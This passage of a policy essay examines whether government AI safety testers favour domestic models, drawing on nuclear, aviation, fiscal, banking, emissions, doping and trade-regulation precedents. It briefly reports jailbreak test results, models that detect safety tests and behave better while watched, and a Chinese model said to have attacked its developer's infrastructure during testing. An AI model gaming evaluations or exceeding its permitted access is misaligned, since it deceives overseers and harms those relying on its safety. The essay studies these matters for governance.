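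Anthropic's Claude models came out safest. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's were level with them or close behind, while Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were less consistent. Jailbreaks made the Llama models fail several times as often, and in some cases orders of magnitude more often, while some Claude results improved under attack. Tong and colleagues also criticised a Chinese model by name, reporting that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary V3.2 on many measures.

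The Chinese tester put Claude first, which is good evidence against crude severity toward foreign models, because a tester determined to make American AI look dangerous would not have done so. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is among the American developers most openly hostile to Beijing, and in September 2025 it barred Chinese-owned companies from using its models.

The Beijing ranking is weaker evidence against domestic leniency, which could still have raised DeepSeek's position. It rates DeepSeek about as safe as OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, where DeepSeek did far worse than the American models. However, CAISI tested older DeepSeek models with a different attack, and the Beijing ranking covers many risks unrelated to jailbreaks. Tong and colleagues have released their benchmark, so an outsider could run its questions on the models CAISI tested and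 try CAISI's jailbreak on DeepSeek V3.2. If V3.2 did as badly as its predecessors, the Beijing ranking would seem to place DeepSeek too high.

Claude's lead may also be partly an artefact of testing, because some models detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, measured this awareness in fictional scenarios. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 per cent, while Chinese models had scored near zero months earlier. Even a fair tester could therefore have overrated the American models in early 2026.

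Both groups publish in English and want foreign researchers to take them seriously, so they have a reason to be fair that a regulator may lack. Their fairness is therefore weak evidence of how CAC officials treat a company in a private test.

### Official warnings about American technology

Chinese regulators have made serious accusations against American chip companies. In May 2023 the CAC announced that Micron's memory chips had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that the US government had just allowed Nvidia to sell to China again. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

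The evidence behind these warnings was much thinner than CAISI's. In its Micron notice, the CAC called the security problems relatively serious but didn't describe any of them, explain how the reviewers had found them or compare Micron's chips with a competitor's. It based its public case against Nvidia on American politicians' calls for tracking devices in exported chips and on remarks it attributed to unnamed American experts. By contrast, CAISI published its methods and comparisons for GLM-5.2, so readers can find the weak points in them.

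China had commercial and diplomatic motives in both cases. It wants its own companies to replace American chip suppliers, and the Micron review followed American restrictions on China's chip industry. These motives make undue severity toward American companies plausible but don't prove it, since the CAC may have had evidence that it kept secret. The comparison with CAISI is also somewhat unfair, because the CAC was making regulatory decisions about hardware, not publishing tests of models. The American ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software is a closer match, and in that case the Commerce Department at least explained which Russian laws worried it.

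Chinese officials have less reason to issue a CAISI-style report on GPT-5.5 or Claude, because the Chinese public can't legally buy either one. Testing these models is also harder for officials because they can't download the weights. But they could still produce such a report on American models. The Shanghai researchers reached closed American models through the developers' interfaces, and anyone in China can download an American open-weight model such as Gemma. Some Chinese programmers also use American models through resellers, so a warning would be relevant to them.

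### What Chinese companies disclose

People sometimes cite the silence of Chinese developers as evidence that China goes easy on them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results, citing Reuters:

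| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

This count measures what companies publish, not how the state judges them. The companies may have tested many of these models privately, and any they offered to the Chinese public should have gone through the CAC's assessment. The count also gives a minor variant from 2021 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026. It includes no American companies, so it can't show whether Chinese officials would have demanded more from an American developer.

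The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, an American company, DeepSeek, a Chinese one, and Mistral, a European one, which suggests that poor safety practice isn't limited to China. DeepSeek's failing grade is consistent with its good position in the Beijing ranking, because the index grades how a company manages risk, while the ranking measures how its models answer.

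Chinese companies have begun to disclose more about risk since SemiAnalysis finished its count. In November 2026, Z.ai and the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI published a joint plan for managing risk, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). In December, the state-run Global Times praised DeepSeek for a new risk policy and MiniMax for limiting what the public could do with its M4 model. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), MiniMax disclosed that M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure during testing. A state newspaper was thus willing to publicise the dangers of a Chinese model, though it presented them as proof of the company's responsibility and, by implication, its technical strength.

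MiniMax will offer the restricted abilities only to approved research institutions in China. Foreign testers have so far been able to check claims about Chinese models by downloading them. If other developers follow MiniMax, foreign testers will be less able to do this, and domestic leniency will be easier to hide. The few published comparisons show no consistent preference for Chinese models, but the CAC's private scores could contain a large bias in either direction that outsiders could not detect.

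## Separating safety testing from industry promotion and political control

Governments have faced the same conflict of interest in nuclear power, aviation and public finance, where the people responsible for reporting problems worked for someone who wanted favorable reports. A common reform is to make them independent of that person or office. A fully independent safety body has no duty to promote the industry, and no minister can dismiss its head, cut its budget or stop its reports. Few agencies have had all of these protections, and some that had several were still lenient toward the companies they oversaw.

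### The US Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both build a civilian nuclear industry and regulate its safety. Its commissioners had some of the protection that reformers want for AI testers. They served five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But a commissioner who found reactors too dangerous would have been admitting that the commission's effort to build the industry was in trouble.

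The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) withheld unfavorable safety findings. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a very severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. When researchers updated the study in 1964 and 1965, the worst estimate rose to about 45,000 deaths, partly because reactors were getting larger. The AEC published no new report, and the working papers became public only in 1973.

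The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Its regulators moved to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its research and promotional work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The NRC's later record is mixed. In January 1979 it withdrew its support for the summary of a reassuring reactor safety study that the AEC had begun, after reviewers found that the study understated its uncertainty. An agency that also promoted reactors would have found that harder. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, many of whose staff had come from the AEC.

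The NRC could still be lenient decades later, even toward a company it had no duty to promote. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but let it run until February 2002 after the owner objected. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid as far as its thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost.

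### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2007 reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged NISA to be effectively independent, though they suggested the law could make this clearer. That year NISA asked the Chubu Electric Power Company to gather supporters for a public meeting and arrange favourable questions, as the company disclosed in 2011.

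In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that TEPCO and the nuclear safety regulator, NISA, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA hadn't made TEPCO fix the problem.

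In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms with parliament's consent, and the law restricts its officials' return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

The new authority has made decisions that cost domestic companies a lot of money. From 2021 to 2023 it barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first time it had refused a restart under the post-Fukushima rules. By the end of that year, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted.

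The separation isn't complete. In 2022, officials from the authority's secretariat privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with the industry ministry before the authority's members had considered the question in public. The members approved the change the following February by four votes to one.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX

The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also used to promote the industry it regulated. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and later that year Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's duties. (The law still tells the FAA to consider "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics".)

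This did not make the FAA independent of Boeing. The agency has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. In 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose new software could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know this never found out.

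Two MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019. The House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020) revealed a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who did checks for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

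Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. The act also gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who do checks on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them, though Boeing still employed and paid the people doing the checks.

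In early 2024 a group of experts set up under the act found that Boeing had reorganised this work but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against employees. That January a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing, but also found that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed. The accident was a failure of factory inspection, so it is weaker evidence about whether the 2020 reform improved the certification of new designs.

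CAISI depends on developers too. If Congress ended its promotional duties tomorrow, it would still need OpenAI's cooperation to test OpenAI's next model.

### Why the three cases are weak evidence

All three cases compare an agency before and after a reform, without a similar unreformed agency as a control. The reforms also followed disasters or scandals, which would have made officials more careful however their agencies were organised. Japan introduced stricter safety standards soon after it created the new authority, so it is hard to separate the effect of the standards from the effect of independence.

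Accident counts can't settle the question either, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a country has a major nuclear accident once every 20 years on average, and a reform changes nothing. The chance of no accident in the next 14 years is e^(−14/20), or about 50 per cent. Japan's record since 2012 is even less informative, because most of its reactors were shut down for much of the period.

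Decisions against domestic companies are better evidence than a lack of accidents, because they are more common than accidents and show what the regulator was willing to do. By that measure, Japan's reform looks the most successful of the three. The Davis-Besse and Boeing cases show that a regulator without a promotional mandate can still be lenient, but not how lenient it would have been with one.

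### Governments that forecast their own economies

Economists have better data on a similar problem, bias in official forecasts. A finance ministry that forecasts its own country's growth and budget deficit knows a lot about the subject, but it has to make many debatable assumptions and works for politicians who want a good result. A state evaluator testing a domestic AI model is in much the same position. Bias is easier to measure in forecasts because the true figures are known within a few years, whereas nobody may ever learn whether a model that passed a safety test was dangerous.

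*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so for years further ahead, whereas honest errors would have roughly cancelled out.

| Forecast horizon | Average over-optimism about the budget balance (share of GDP) | Average over-optimism about growth (percentage points) |
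|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| Two years | 0.8% | 1.1 |
| Three years | 1.5% | 1.8 |

The three-year budget error is half the European Union's deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP. The bias grew as the forecasts became less certain, which fits the idea that people can more easily favour the result they want when the evidence is weak.

Chile was an exception. Its official forecasts were not overly optimistic on average, which Frankel attributes to its institutions. The finance ministry prepares the budget, but independent panels of experts estimate the long-run price of copper, Chile's main export, and the economy's normal growth rate. The ministry therefore can't make the budget look better by assuming a copper boom. An AI tester could copy this by letting outside experts choose its benchmarks and alarm thresholds while its own staff ran the tests.

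*Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that governments were especially over-optimistic when their deficits were already above the 3 per cent limit. They kept forecasting a rapid improvement that didn't come. One would expect this if officials started with the forecast they needed, since 2.9 per cent avoids trouble that 3.1 per cent would cause. A developer or ministry that will face restrictions once a model crosses a danger threshold has the same reason to prefer a score just below it.

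The bias was smaller in euro-area countries where an independent fiscal institution produced the forecasts. These public bodies, often called fiscal councils, assess or forecast the government's finances but don't set taxes or spending.

This is stronger evidence than the history of a single agency because it compares countries with and without such institutions over the same years. It still isn't proof, because countries weren't assigned fiscal councils at random, and a government that creates one may already care more about honest accounts. Few euro-area countries had independent forecasts in this period, so a handful of well-run governments could explain much of the difference.

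*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) addresses part of this problem by comparing official and private forecasts for the same countries. From 1999 to 2007, euro-area governments avoided forecasting deficits above 3 per cent, while private forecasters showed no such pattern. Both groups were forecasting the same economies, so differences between countries can't explain the gap, and the most likely reason is the forecasters' incentives.

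Independence removes a motive for error but doesn't make anyone good at forecasting. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, founded in 2010 to take forecasting away from the Treasury, predicted for much of that decade a recovery in productivity that didn't happen. The fiscal studies also measure only leniency toward one's own side, so they are no evidence that making an American tester independent would stop it from exaggerating the dangers of Chinese models, if it does so at all.

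### A legal basis for the American centre

A commerce secretary created CAISI, and another could close it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the proposal that has advanced furthest, would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, a week after its introduction. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after that vote.

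The bill would make the centre harder to abolish without making it very independent. The table compares the bill's 16 June text with the law that created the NRC.

| | NRC (1974 law) | AI testing centre (2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Separate agency | Inside NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Leadership | Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate | One director, appointed by the commerce secretary |
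| Term | Five years | None fixed |
| Grounds for dismissal | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | No limits |
| Promotional duty | None | Ensure continued American leadership in AI |
| Power over companies | Grants and withdraws licences | None |

The bill requires the centre to evaluate both American models and those of foreign adversaries, which would prevent it from testing only Chinese ones. The director "may" publish an evaluation but doesn't have to. That wording at least gives the choice to the director instead of the White House. If officials ordered another pause like the one in June 2026, the director could legally publish anyway, but the commerce secretary could then legally dismiss the director.

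A confidentiality clause could make the published record more lopsided. The centre would need a developer's consent to release information the developer had given it. This is reasonable for trade secrets, but a developer might argue that the clause also covers results from an unreleased model. The clause would not restrict results on Chinese open-weight models, which the centre can download. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that the clause does not cover the centre's own findings.

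The larger Great American AI Act has less chance of passing in its original form. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre. It would also override some state AI laws, which Transformer reports all but ended its chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors have therefore tried to pass parts of it separately. One part, the FRONTIER Act, became a bill on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, with stricter rules for larger developers.

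The draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license the private auditors that large developers must hire. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary, who is responsible for promoting American business, would still appoint the centre's director.

### Fixed terms and protected money

A fixed term gives an official little protection if the president can end it early. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures American unemployment, has a four-year term. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures, and accused her without evidence of rigging them. CAISI is in a similar position to the bureau, since each belongs to a department whose political leaders have a stake in what it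 measures.

Legal limits on dismissal are stronger, but they may not hold either. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons that the 1974 law requires. The Supreme Court has also restricted such limits, ruling in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single director of that powerful regulator from dismissal. The Court might treat a testing centre with no power over companies differently, but Congress can't count on it.

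Funding can also create dependence. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's 2026 appropriation. The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" in committee and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it.

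The Institute for Progress also suggests other sources of money, each of which would give someone different a hold over the centre:

| Source | Who could withhold the money |
|---|---|
| Direct appropriation | Congress |
| Money moved from other NIST work | NIST's leaders |
| Commerce's fund for one-off expenses | The department's leaders |
| Evaluations that other agencies pay for | The agencies waiting for the results |
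| A nonprofit NIST foundation | Donors, which could include AI companies |

A direct multi-year appropriation would protect the centre best, since an official who disliked one report couldn't quickly cut the money. A foundation could pay for fellowships without much risk, but it would be a bad way to fund tests of a donor's models. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That request is consistent with wanting either a competent government tester or one that OpenAI finds easy to work with.

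Some proposals to strengthen the centre don't aim to make it independent. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to give the centre a legal basis and $50 million to $100 million a year, partly to protect its mission from political turnover. It also wants the centre to "help industry win the AI race through government support" and act as a "front door" for companies seeking deregulation. That would combine safety testing and industry promotion in one office, much as the AEC combined regulation and promotion.

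### What a separate body could lose

Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department could weaken it. The nuclear and aviation regulators can demand information because companies need their approval. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, and developers may cooperate partly because Commerce can block their models with export controls. An independent centre with no legal right to test models would lose that leverage and might have to be even more careful not to offend developers. Congress would need to require developers to provide access to their models when it granted the centre independence.

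Ministers can also easily ignore a distant agency. Britain's institute sits inside a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. These connections probably help the institute get ministers' attention, and they haven't stopped it from finding flaws in American models. A tester can therefore be close to ministers without being visibly lenient, at least toward another country's companies.

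The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a compromise in which the centre would stay in Commerce with a much larger budget, and its director could send warnings directly to the president and the National Security Council. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would examine the quality of its science. The direct channel would stop a commerce secretary from suppressing a warning. But the director would also become the president's main adviser on AI risks, and a director who wants the president to keep listening would have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

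The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, the Dutch fiscal council, is formally part of the economics ministry, but it chooses its methods and publishes its forecasts independently. Like CAISI, it can't make the government do anything, so its influence comes from publishing. Its example suggests that for a tester without regulatory powers, a protected right to publish may matter more than where the tester is located in government. Protecting that right would also be cheaper than creating an agency, and Congress could do it in the current bill by changing "may" to "shall" and listing narrow exceptions for security.

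Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the Department of War or the State Department. Each has useful expertise, but none is neutral. The Department of Energy inherited much of the AEC's promotional work, and the America First Policy Institute notes that the department is building an AI data centre with Nvidia and Oracle. The Department of War buys AI models and has quarrelled with Anthropic over how the department may use them. A national security department would have less reason than Commerce to protect American companies' sales, but it could gain money and authority from a frightening report on a Chinese model, as the Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missiles. It would also find it easier to classify the evidence. Moving the centre to such a department could therefore make testing less lenient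 toward American models but harsher toward foreign ones.

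## Giving the judgment to a body outside the home state

Wherever Congress puts the American testing centre, it will belong to a government that wants American AI companies to succeed. A more radical reform would give the decision to a body outside that government, such as a supranational institution like the European Central Bank, a panel that two countries appoint jointly, or another country's agency. An outside body has little to lose if a company it reviews loses sales, though it may have loyalties of its own. The best evidence on whether this works comes from banking, where researchers have compared how local and outside supervisors judge the same bank or borrower.

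### Two supervisors for the same bank

An American bank with a state charter answers to both its state's banking department and a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. State officials have more reason than federal ones to worry that being hard on a bank will hurt local jobs and lending. But comparing the average ratings of state and federal supervisors would show little about their leniency, because banks choose their charters. If weak banks looked for lenient supervisors, those supervisors would have worse banks to rate, and their ratings might not look lenient.

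A 1994 law made a better comparison possible. To reduce paperwork, it led state and federal supervisors to take turns examining the same bank, with each turn lasting 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied the results from 1996 to 2010. Each examination produces a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), which depends on three things:

rating = condition of the bank + severity of the supervisor + chance

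State and federal supervisors take turns examining a bank according to the calendar, so neither regularly arrives when the bank is in worse shape. Researchers can therefore subtract a bank's average state rating from its average federal rating to cancel out the bank's condition and isolate the difference in severity.

Federal supervisors were clearly stricter:

| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal supervisors | Made by state supervisors |
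|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgment. The measured gap probably understates the real difference, because some banks tidied their accounts in the months before a federal examination.

State supervisors were especially lenient when the local economy was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by about half. States that spent less on training examiners were also more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners were lenient to please future employers. State supervisors were stricter where more examiners went on to jobs in finance, perhaps because those states had better examiners.

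The ratings alone can't show whether the states were too lenient or the federal supervisors too harsh, but later events suggest that the states were too lenient. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40 per cent more likely to get into severe difficulty later. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. These are correlations, and banks' own problems could have caused some of the disagreement, but the federal supervisors don't seem to have been raising false alarms. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), by other researchers, builds on the finding and uses the same rotation to study what happens to banks that face strict supervision early in a crisis.

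Two institutes could copy this design by taking turns testing each developer's new models on a fixed schedule. If one regularly found more danger in the same developer's models, the schedule would rule out the explanation that it had been given the more dangerous ones. AI models change faster than banks, though, so it might take many turns to detect a difference between the institutes.

### The European Central Bank takes over the large banks

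Federal supervisors come from outside the state but from the same country, so a European reform is closer to the international case. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of about 130 large banks in the euro area, most with assets above €30 billion. National authorities continued to supervise smaller ones, and both groups remained subject to the same rules.

In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) used German records of individual loans to see what changed when some banks moved to ECB supervision. They looked at companies that borrowed both from one of these banks and from a bank that stayed under German supervision. A change in a company's finances would affect both loans.

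They measured strictness by the *risk weight* a bank gave each loan. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' capital, and riskier loans require more. Large banks calculate the weights with their own models, which the supervisor has to approve. Suppose a bank lends €100 million and needs capital worth 10.5 per cent of the weighted amount. It needs €5.25 million at a risk weight of 50 per cent and about €6 million at 57 per cent, so it saves money when its supervisor accepts a low weight.

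Before the takeover, the large banks reported weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, although the large banks lost more on those loans. After the takeover, their weights rose by about 7 points relative to the smaller banks', and the difference disappeared. German supervisors had apparently been lenient toward their biggest banks. They hadn't been lenient toward banks with heavy losses, so the leniency seems to have depended more on a bank's size than on its distress. A government's AI tester might likewise be most lenient toward its largest developers.

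Large banks faced other new pressures around 2014, including a special ECB review of their accounts, and these could have raised the weights too. But the make-up of the ECB's supervisory teams provides a further test. A German bank with a subsidiary in Spain gets some Spanish supervisors on its team, while one with a subsidiary in the United States gets no American ones. Among banks of similar size, those with a smaller share of supervisors from their home country reported higher risk weights. *Transnational banking supervision, distance-to-distress and credit risk* (Alves, Marques and Silva, 2022) also compared banks under the ECB with similar ones in European countries outside the scheme, and its results suggest that ECB supervision moved banks further from failure.

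The reform had drawbacks. The large banks' models became worse at predicting which borrowers would default on safer loans. Haselmann and colleagues attribute this to the ECB knowing less about the banks than local supervisors did. Risky lending also moved to the smaller banks that the ECB didn't supervise directly, and companies that had relied on the large banks cut sales and jobs. Similarly, an international AI tester might know less than a national one about how a developer trained a model, and if it tested only the biggest developers, smaller ones might release the riskiest products.

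### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval from only one national authority to sell a model in every member country. Volkswagen got many of its approvals from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, an agency of the German transport ministry. The ministry also looked after the car industry, on which hundreds of thousands of German jobs depended.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen diesels on American roads and found between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. American regulators investigated and announced in September 2015 that the cars' software recognised official tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, most of them in Europe.

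Volkswagen had deceived the KBA, so the approvals don't prove that the agency was knowingly lenient. But it had reason to check, because the European Commission's scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The KBA's later conduct is stronger evidence of leniency. In 2023 a German court ruled that the agency had unlawfully approved a software update that still reduced the pollution controls at ordinary outdoor temperatures.

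A dispute with Italy makes the role of nationality clearer, because each country was tougher on the other's carmaker than on its own. In 2016 the KBA tested Fiat cars and accused the company of using software that cut the pollution controls after 22 minutes, when the official test lasts about 20. Fiat denied cheating, and the Italian transport ministry, which had approved the cars, supported it. The European Commission then opened legal proceedings against Germany for failing to penalise Volkswagen and against Italy over Fiat.

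The EU's 2018 type-approval regulation, which took effect in September 2020, left approvals with national authorities but added outside checks. The Commission can now test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. National authorities must also test a minimum number of cars already on sale, including models that another country approved. The regulation's effect on leniency is hard to tell because the EU had started requiring emissions tests on real roads in 2017. Cleaner cars since then could be the result of better tests, stricter authorities or both.

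American regulators discovered Volkswagen's fraud partly because they had no stake in the company's success, but they might also have welcomed the chance to punish a competitor of General Motors. Their later treatment of an American company offers some reassurance. In 2024 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over similar accusations, the largest civil penalty ever under the US Clean Air Act.

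### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

International sport relies on national laboratories to test athletes for banned drugs. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits the laboratories and sets their methods. The Moscow laboratory was accredited, but it depended on the Russian sports ministry, which wanted Russian athletes to win.

In 2016, Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor investigating for WADA, described how the ministry controlled the results. When a first test suggested that an athlete had taken drugs, the laboratory told a deputy minister, who decided whether to protect the athlete. The laboratory then reported protected athletes' samples as clean. McLaren found records of 577 suspicious samples, 312 of which the ministry had ordered the laboratory to hide. This is one of the clearest documented cases of domestic leniency, because the testers knowingly reported false results.

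Outside supervision failed to stop Russia's doping scheme. The Moscow laboratory kept its accreditation for years, and foreign experts worked in the Russian laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Russian officials evaded them by passing urine samples through a hole in the wall at night and replacing them with clean ones. The scheme came out mainly because insiders talked to journalists. Visiting experts who watch a test can't vouch for its result if the home government controls the building.

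WADA suspended the laboratory in November 2015, and British officials helped run drug testing in Russia while the country's own agency was barred. In 2018 the International Testing Agency, a new body in Switzerland, began to take over testing programmes from sports federations and the International Olympic Committee. It chooses whom to test, arranges the collection of samples and handles the cases that follow, while accredited laboratories still do the analysis. It isn't completely independent, since Olympic officials have seats on its board and its clients pay for its work. No one has a good measure of how much it has helped, because a rise in positive tests could mean better testing or more doping, and national agencies still test many athletes at home.

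### How the Commerce Department judges foreign sellers

Bank supervisors, the KBA and the Moscow laboratory had reasons to protect the companies or athletes they judged. In American anti-dumping cases, the Commerce Department has reasons to rule against the foreign companies it judges. A foreign company is *dumping* if it sells a product in the United States for less than its "normal value", which is usually its price at home. The department, which also houses CAISI, calculates the difference as a percentage called the dumping margin. If a separate commission finds that the imports have injured an American industry, the margin becomes an extra import duty. Unlike the foreign company, its American competitors can vote in American elections, and they usually brought the complaint.

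Blonigen (2006), in *Evolving discretionary practices of U.S. antidumping activity*, examined 1,590 dumping margins from cases filed between 1980 and 2000. The average margin rose from about 15 per cent in the early 1980s to over 60 per cent by 2000. Changes in the law and in which countries faced complaints explained little of the rise. The main cause was the Commerce Department's growing use of methods it could choose for itself.

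The most important was how the department treated missing information. When a foreign company doesn't supply all the data the department asks for, officials can fill the gaps with other evidence, which often comes from the American companies that complained. If they decide that the foreign company failed to cooperate, they can choose the evidence least favourable to it. In 1980, when Toshiba left out some details about its microwave ovens, the department used the company's own brochures and offered to consider more information later. By 1988 the department was much stricter. When Mitutoyo, another Japanese company, failed to answer one section of a questionnaire, officials cited a policy of assigning the highest margin in the complaint.

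Unfavourable evidence of this kind added about 63 percentage points to a margin, or about 74 when Blonigen compared companies within the same case. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a company that is dumping heavily has more reason to hide its records. But the effect also grew over time, which is harder to explain by the companies' behaviour.

The department also used a method called *zeroing*, which can show dumping where there is none if a company's prices vary enough. Suppose a company's normal value is $100 and it makes two sales in America, one at $90 and one at $110. Its average price is $100, so on average it isn't dumping. With zeroing, the department counts the $10 shortfall on the first sale but treats the $10 surplus on the second as zero. The total shortfall is then $10 on sales of $200, a dumping margin of 5 per cent.

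Bown and Prusa (2011), in *U.S. Anti-dumping*, collected 74 margins from World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes for which they could learn what would have happened without zeroing. There would have been no duty in 42 cases and a lower one in another 30. Governments probably took their strongest cases to the WTO, so zeroing is likely to have raised a smaller share of all American margins. But an earlier Cato Institute study, which used confidential company data, found that zeroing had raised the margin in 17 of 18 calculations.

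This is good evidence that officials judging foreign companies can gradually adopt harsh methods without inventing any data. It doesn't quite prove that they are harsher on foreign companies, because the department doesn't calculate dumping margins for American companies selling at home. American companies may legally sell below average cost in many situations where a foreign company would face a duty, so the double standard is partly in the law, and replacing the officials wouldn't remove it.

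### Review by joint panels and the WTO

In 1989 a trade agreement between the United States and Canada let companies appeal anti-dumping and subsidy decisions to a joint panel instead of a national court. Each government appoints two of the five members. If the governments can't agree on the fifth, they draw lots for the right to choose. The panel has to apply the same law and the same standard of review as the court it replaces.

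The NAFTA panels were far more likely than American courts to overturn American agencies. Colares and Bohn (2007), in *NAFTA's Double Standards of Review*, counted 42 completed panel reviews of American decisions up to 2005. The panels left the decision unchanged in 14 of them, a rate about half that of American courts. In 25 cases the duties fell or the panel overturned a finding of injury. Colares (2008), in *Alternative Methods of Appellate Review in Trade Remedy Cases*, confirmed the difference between panels and courts statistically.

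Colares and Bohn also counted how often a panel sent an issue back to an American agency against the agency's wishes:

| Who objected | Objections | Sent back against the agency's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies and importers | 270 | 119 (44%) |
| American industries | 69 | 3 (4%) |

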